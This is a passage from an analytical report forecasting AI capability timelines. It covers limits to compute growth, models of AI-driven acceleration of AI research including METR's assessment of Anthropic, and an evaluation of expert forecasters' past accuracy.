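A slowdown in 2029 would delay only the milestones that come after it. On the 3.6-month trend, the horizon still passes one work-year in August 2028, but on the seven-month trend, that date moves from spring 2030 to summer 2031. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern using OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moved month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability and delayed them by seven years at 80%. Those dates now look too late, at least for 50%, because a month's work is only about two doublings beyond the horizon of late 2026.

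The rule can't explain why time horizons began growing roughly twice as fast in 2024, when training compute wasn't growing any faster. If only the half of the current growth rate that predates this speed-up depends on compute, halving compute growth cuts the total rate by a quarter and lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.8. If all of it depends on compute, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months. The model also assumes that AI can't make up for scarce compute by doing more of the research itself.

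### Limits to 2030 and beyond

Epoch AI's dashboard describes the growth of training compute as likely to continue through 2030. But *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter from May 2026, forecasts that the leading companies will run short of room to grow within a few years. Its estimates start from OpenAI's published figures for data-centre power capacity, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity about tripled each year, and compute roughly quadrupled because chips also became more efficient.

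The electricity supply can't support annual tripling for long. Five more years of it would bring OpenAI's capacity to about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030. At Epoch AI's rate of a million American homes per gigawatt, that would supply about three times as many homes as the United States has. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would already have slowed to 2.5 times a year.

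A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already be starting the sites they want to open at the end of 2028. Where a grid connection takes longer than construction, it determines when the site opens. Power is therefore likely to slow national or company-wide growth between 2028 and 2030, and could stop particular projects much sooner. Forecasters should be able to see the slowdown about two years ahead by counting the sites under construction.

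Chip supply is a separate limit on growth. An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips, even when there are plenty of processors. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

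Leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than chip production has grown by taking a larger share of the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 40% by mid-2028 and over 80% by the end of 2030. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. They will reach this limit sooner if Google, Meta and others also increase their shares.

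Some evidence suggests that shortages of memory and packaging aren't yet getting worse. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured in a way that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But one good quarter for one supplier can't show that the whole industry will avoid a shortage.

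Finance could slow growth sooner than power or chips, because investors can change their minds in a few weeks. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, and the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for 2027. Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total investment to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to reach at least $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

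The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made it harder to raise such sums, particularly for cloud companies that already put most of their operating profits into data centres. Growing demand is a reason to expect investment to recover. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. By May, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, slightly more than the $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter.

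Compute would keep growing even if investment stopped rising, because companies would still add chips and each new dollar would buy more performance. If production had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year of flat investment, 1.7-fold in the second and eventually about 1.5-fold a year. Construction already paid for would delay this slowdown by a year or two.

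The table converts these limits into doubling times. It starts from fourfold yearly growth in compute and shows what happens if half or all of the pace behind today's 3.6-month doubling time depends on compute.

| Limit | When it could start to bind | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time if half depends on compute | If all does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies grow only as fast as chip supply | 2028 to 2030 | 2.5 to 3 times | 4.0 to 4.3 months | 4.5 to 5.4 months |
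| Growth in power falls from 3 times a year to 1.5 | 2028 to 2030 | 2 times | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |
| Investment stays flat | 2027, with most of the effect from 2028 | 1.9 times, falling to 1.5 | 4.9 months, rising to 5.6 | 7.8 months, rising to 12.5 |

The tightest limit at any moment determines the pace, so these delays aren't additive. A company without electricity, for example, has no use for extra chips.

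A smaller limit, on the length of training runs, may arrive first. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that leading models will reach this length around 2027. If companies don't compensate by using more chips, training compute will then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If software's threefold growth continues, this slowdown would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time to about 4.1 months.

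Of the limits on growth, the supply of data is the hardest to put a date on. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion words and word fragments of high-quality text, and that developers will have used them all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Training wouldn't stop then, because models can practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and companies can generate new text. Both work better for mathematics than for subjects where quality is a matter of judgement. In the worst case, all the gains in software efficiency have come from better data, and those gains end completely. Effective compute would then grow fivefold a year instead of fifteenfold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about six.

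None of these limits would halt progress by 2031. But extending the 3.6-month pace beyond about 2029 assumes either that AI revenue will be enough to pay for a far larger industry, or that software will improve quickly enough to offset slower growth in compute.

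## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Better software could make up for scarce chips if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves AI software. Each improvement would make AI a better researcher, which would improve the software further. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. A forecast of five to ten years has to allow for it, because it could shorten doubling times while limits on compute lengthen them.

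### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much a company gets out of each calculation. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling S doubles the research they can do. In the simplest model, software then improves at this rate:

dS/dt = k · S^(1 + a − b)

Here k sets the starting pace. The exponent a is the return to research effort, the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1%. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When S rises by 1%, the same effort produces b% less growth.

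Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of k · S^(a − b). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if a exceeds b, stay the same length if the two are equal, which is exponential growth, and get longer if b is larger. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 7.6 months, which matches software's estimated threefold growth a year.

| a − b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 | Time for 20 |
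|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 4.3 years | 12.8 years | 64 years |
| 0 | the same | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.7 years |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |

When a − b is 0.2, the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … adds up to 7.7, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 times the length of the first, or just under five years. But the time taken by the first five doublings differs by less than two years across the three cases, so they are hard to distinguish from early data.

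No real process follows such a curve to the end. By the sixteenth doubling, software would have to double in under a month, which is less time than companies need to train a leading model. Every program also needs some computation to do its work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that frictions typically bend this kind of growth into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. The model is useful for asking whether the next few doublings will get shorter, but the date at which the formula becomes infinite is meaningless.

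A forecaster can instead treat the loop as a jump of limited size. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, which would put AI at least two years ahead of its trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-year lead makes them about a hundred times longer.

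### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

People still do much of the research, so the loop is weaker today than in the simple model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is a/b in the simple model
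- the gain in research productivity from more capable AI
- the gain in capability from better software

They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that gaining one point on the ECI takes roughly 15% better software. A point is therefore enough to produce the next one if it makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, so the product is about 0.6 (1 × 9/15).

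A loop of that strength would die out if companies stopped adding people and chips, but it would speed up progress while they kept adding them. Each gain produces a further gain 60% as large, then 60% of that, and so on. In the long run, software would grow about two and a half times as fast as it would from the added inputs alone. A company could therefore double its pace through AI without having started a self-sustaining acceleration.

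The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure is rising. The evidence on the return to research is no stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the estimates behind such claims use weak data and badly specified models. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown so quickly that steady progress has required ever more researchers.

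The loop could also exceed 1 for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total compute by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%. AI would then have to improve the other process for progress to continue.

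### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

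The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The main public evidence is that growth in Anthropic's own version of the ECI sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this area.

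Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, saying that they could help other developers move faster. Much of the hidden evidence also has several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so the 80% is an informed guess.

Two facts give some reason to discount that guess. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing that can gain from appearing to make fast progress.

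Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that by November Anthropic was telling investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

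### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7-fold due to AI, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

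| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
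| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

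The agreement between the methods in the table is less impressive than it looks, because several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in those sources would shift several dates together.

METR's finding also revealed a serious failure in the group's full model. Even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

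The February 2027 date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few runs of the old model that happened to match the new figure. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

A forecaster who fully trusted the old model shouldn't have accepted the 1.7-fold speed-up so readily either. A starting chance of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against, so METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were smaller, just to raise the chance to 50%. An estimate with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 is hardly evidence that strong.

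The better reason to accept a large speed-up is that the old model was overconfident. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

### What researchers' own reports are worth

As Cotra explains, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Software is only one source of progress, so it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to around tenfold.

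Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from its internal models, which seems to fit. But people are poor judges of such gains. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points.

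Very large claims were especially unreliable. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own staff in May and judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions.

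Code output gives a less subjective estimate. Kwa, first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work and AI helped with nothing else, total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may now write programs they barely need. Others at METR disagree with this estimate.

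Kwa's estimate implies a much smaller effect on overall progress than METR's. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, making labour 2.5 times as productive speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.7. At the rates in the previous section, software contributes about two fifths of the growth in effective compute, so overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's plausible range.

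The two estimates cover different months, and AI may help with more than code. Even so, researchers' gain would have had to rise from 2.5 times to about 10 times between spring and October. It seems more likely that AI's direct contribution is smaller than METR guessed, or that something else also contributed.

### Other lines through the same points

Anthropic's models may have been late to benefit from an older advance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so the industry is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents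 of 2024 weren't good enough.

This is a strong alternative because it explains both breaks with one cause. But it doesn't account for the evidence METR saw and couldn't publish, which is METR's main basis for arguing that AI is the cause.

The curve may instead combine a jump with a gentler rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and finds that the data then fit a growth rate 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The post also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them thought it was the largest.

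### Compute and judgement as bottlenecks

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate how much of the speed-up came from extra compute for experiments. If that compute grew in proportion to researchers' productivity, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% puts AI's direct share of the speed-up at 44%. The true share is higher if Anthropic couldn't get that much extra compute, or had to take it from more valuable uses.

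The difference matters for a forecast because AI can't copy chips the way it copies software. If compute for experiments stays fixed, ten times as much research labour would speed up software progress only about 3.5 times. If the return to research is also 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency raises effective research labour about 3.5-fold. That could happen, since better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous, but nobody has measured this effect.

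Greenblatt's formula may even overstate how much labour contributes. It assumes that extra researchers always help somewhat, however little compute each has. If every new idea needs a large experiment, additional researchers would soon add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how far labour can replace compute have been inconclusive.

Research judgement also limits the speedup. If AI made nine tenths of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would work ten times as fast. For a twelvefold gain, at most a twelfth of the original work can remain at human speed. Yet in April, Anthropic described its gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned good ideas after one poor trial. A twelvefold gain is plausible only if judgement takes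 very little of a researcher's time, or if AI has begun to supply it.

Running more experiments might partly replace judgement, because someone who can test ten ideas needn't know in advance which is best. But testing ten ideas takes ten times as much compute as testing one, so compute becomes a worse bottleneck.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, many of which can be checked quickly and automatically. AI could improve much faster at those skills while its progress on work that requires slow human assessment continued at the old pace. METR's twofold estimate likewise covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't support forecasts for the whole economy.

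### What 2027 could settle

Several measurements in 2027 would come out differently depending on whether AI's contribution is compounding or Anthropic's speed-up happened only once.

| Measurement | If the loop is getting stronger | If the speed-up happened once |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's own index | Well above 29 points a year and still rising | Steady at about 29, or falling back towards 15 |
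| Growth at OpenAI and other rivals | A second clear speed-up | No break since 2024 |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Above 15% | Still near 9% |
| Progress when compute for experiments grows no faster | Keeps speeding up | Stops speeding up |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Over half by about the middle of the year | Levels off at work that needs judgement |

The first two measurements distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from METR's. If Anthropic only caught up, its growth should stay roughly steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rivals with equally good agents should speed up as well.

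Outsiders will be able to follow some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures. Research productivity is harder to observe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running randomised trials or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

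The AI Futures Project's six methods date the milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. OpenAI could track progress towards it by repeating its survey question about trading staff for agents. The median answer in autumn 2026 was 40% of the team, and it should move towards 100% as AI becomes able to replace human researchers. If it is still near 40% in mid-2028, all six methods will have been wrong, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development.

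## Weighing expert forecasts by their record

The AI Futures Project gives dates of 2027 and 2028, much earlier than most specialists do. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2030s, so the best guide to how much to trust each group is the accuracy of its earlier forecasts.

### Dates that lie decades apart

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

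Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20% (80% of 25%), and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a very similar ability, will arrive before 2028.

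Anthropic's polls of August 2026 asked a much narrower question, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected this, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It adds that, on average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while employed Americans expected 28%.

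These answers can't be compared with the panel's dates. One discovery requires great ability in one field, while the panel's question requires it in every office occupation at a limited price, so the same person could sensibly answer "by 2030" to one and "2050" to the other. The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public has two possible causes. Staff see models that the public doesn't, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company.

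### The 2022 tournament

The largest scored test of AI forecasts from before ChatGPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity and the trends behind them. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI. The MATH benchmark consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

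| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. In each row, the specialists gave the outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. The product of the four ratios is 65, which would be very strong evidence for the specialists if the outcomes were independent. But all four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so together they provide little more evidence than one outcome would. The fair adjustment in the specialists' favour is therefore closer to threefold, the typical ratio for a single question.

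The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed less than a thirtieth of what the superforecasters predicted. Assuming that all technology moves faster than experts think therefore wouldn't correct these errors.

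Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

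The tournament also tested whether short-run accuracy can identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. Correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on risks by 2100 were near zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

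### Recent forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel made a similar error within weeks. When its spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

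The experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2028, but AI may already be close. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was roughly 17 hours, about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, which has a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, its 80% horizon is about seven hours.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December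 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd attributes his own misses to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also compared benchmark gains in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is about as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

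Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. An error about what AI can do is therefore a poor reason to change an economic forecast by the same amount.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most over-cautious, followed by AI experts, with company leaders slightly too optimistic. But he chose which forecasts to score, and they covered a period when progress had recently sped up. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate over such a period. A decade with a shortage of chips or money could reverse the ranking.

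Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the year-end horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Cotra's guess was above 100 hours, partly because, as Planned Obsolescence explains, AI agents had by then written some very large programs.

If the best horizon grows from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September at METR's November pace, it will be nearly 80 hours at the end of December. That is about twice the top of Cotra's January range and four fifths of the March guess. The March guess was therefore right to go above the January range but may have been slightly too high, although no one has tested the December models on the tasks METR was using in January.

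### Forecasts that ran too fast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought at the start of 2025 that progress might be very fast that year, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by GPT-5's release. METR's revised figure for GPT-5 is 3.6 hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028.

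That correction was too large. At METR's November pace, the horizon will reach two working weeks in early 2027, about a year earlier than his revised forecast. By April 2026 Greenblatt had revised his forecast again, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

Greenblatt says he underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates 20 times. An AI agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so its occasional bad decisions do little damage. He may have overestimated AI on real work. He put horizons on AI companies' internal tasks at a half or a third of METR's, but OpenAI's October figures imply about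 one eighteenth at 50% success.

Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, partly because of METR's new task set and its result for Opus 4.6.

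The *AI 2027* scenario also ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculate that the quantities it predicted had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, however. At 75% of the forecast pace, an event predicted for two years ahead arrives eight months late, and one predicted for ten years ahead arrives more than three years late.

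Company leaders' predictions look much worse under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks the most prominent public claims, marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader commenting on Todd's earlier essay, *The case for AGI by 2030*, points out that Musk has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year since 2015.

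This verdict differs from Todd's partly because they score predictions differently. The website counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline at all. Todd looks at how late it was, and finds that what leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The deadline matters most to an investor with a loan to repay, while a government planning for 2035 can tolerate a year's delay.

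One such forecast is almost due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably passed that level in mathematics. But in November, no model met the standard Epoch AI ordinarily expects of its staff on any task tested, so the forecast looks too early for most disciplines.

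### Why forecasts weaken over several years

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their skill persisted from year to year, but most of the questions closed within a year, so the results are evidence of lasting skill at short-term forecasting.

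Before his team discovered the superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. The decline varies by subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both change slowly compared with AI capability, where a small error in the growth rate can compound more over the same period.

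People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed a decade of surveys in which American finance executives gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time.

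Stretching Cotra's January range by that factor, in doublings on each side of the median, turns 15 to 40 hours into about 7 to 95. The wider range includes the 80 hours that METR's trend implies for the end of December. But it is uncomfortably wide for a forecast of less than a year, and AI forecasters may be better calibrated than finance executives. Three of the five outcomes that Todd scored fell within his ranges, but five outcomes are too few to show whether they are. A factor of 2.7 is best treated as an upper limit, and a forecaster with no scored record could reasonably start at two.

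A question's wording can change a long-range forecast by more than any of these errors. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. One version of a question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another version asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Both versions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap.

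The published dates also depend on choices analysts make after the survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts had to use judgement to fit a full curve to each person's three points and then to merge the curves. These choices matter most for dates well beyond the last point a respondent gave.

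Even careful readers can mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and its first report presented 23% as the probability of the fastest. But the question had asked members to predict other members' views. A member certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to favor the fastest scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

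### Combining forecasters who disagree

The tournament results support combining forecasts over choosing a favourite expert. For example, to estimate the chance that AI will outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by the end of 2036, one would first convert each forecast to that event and date.

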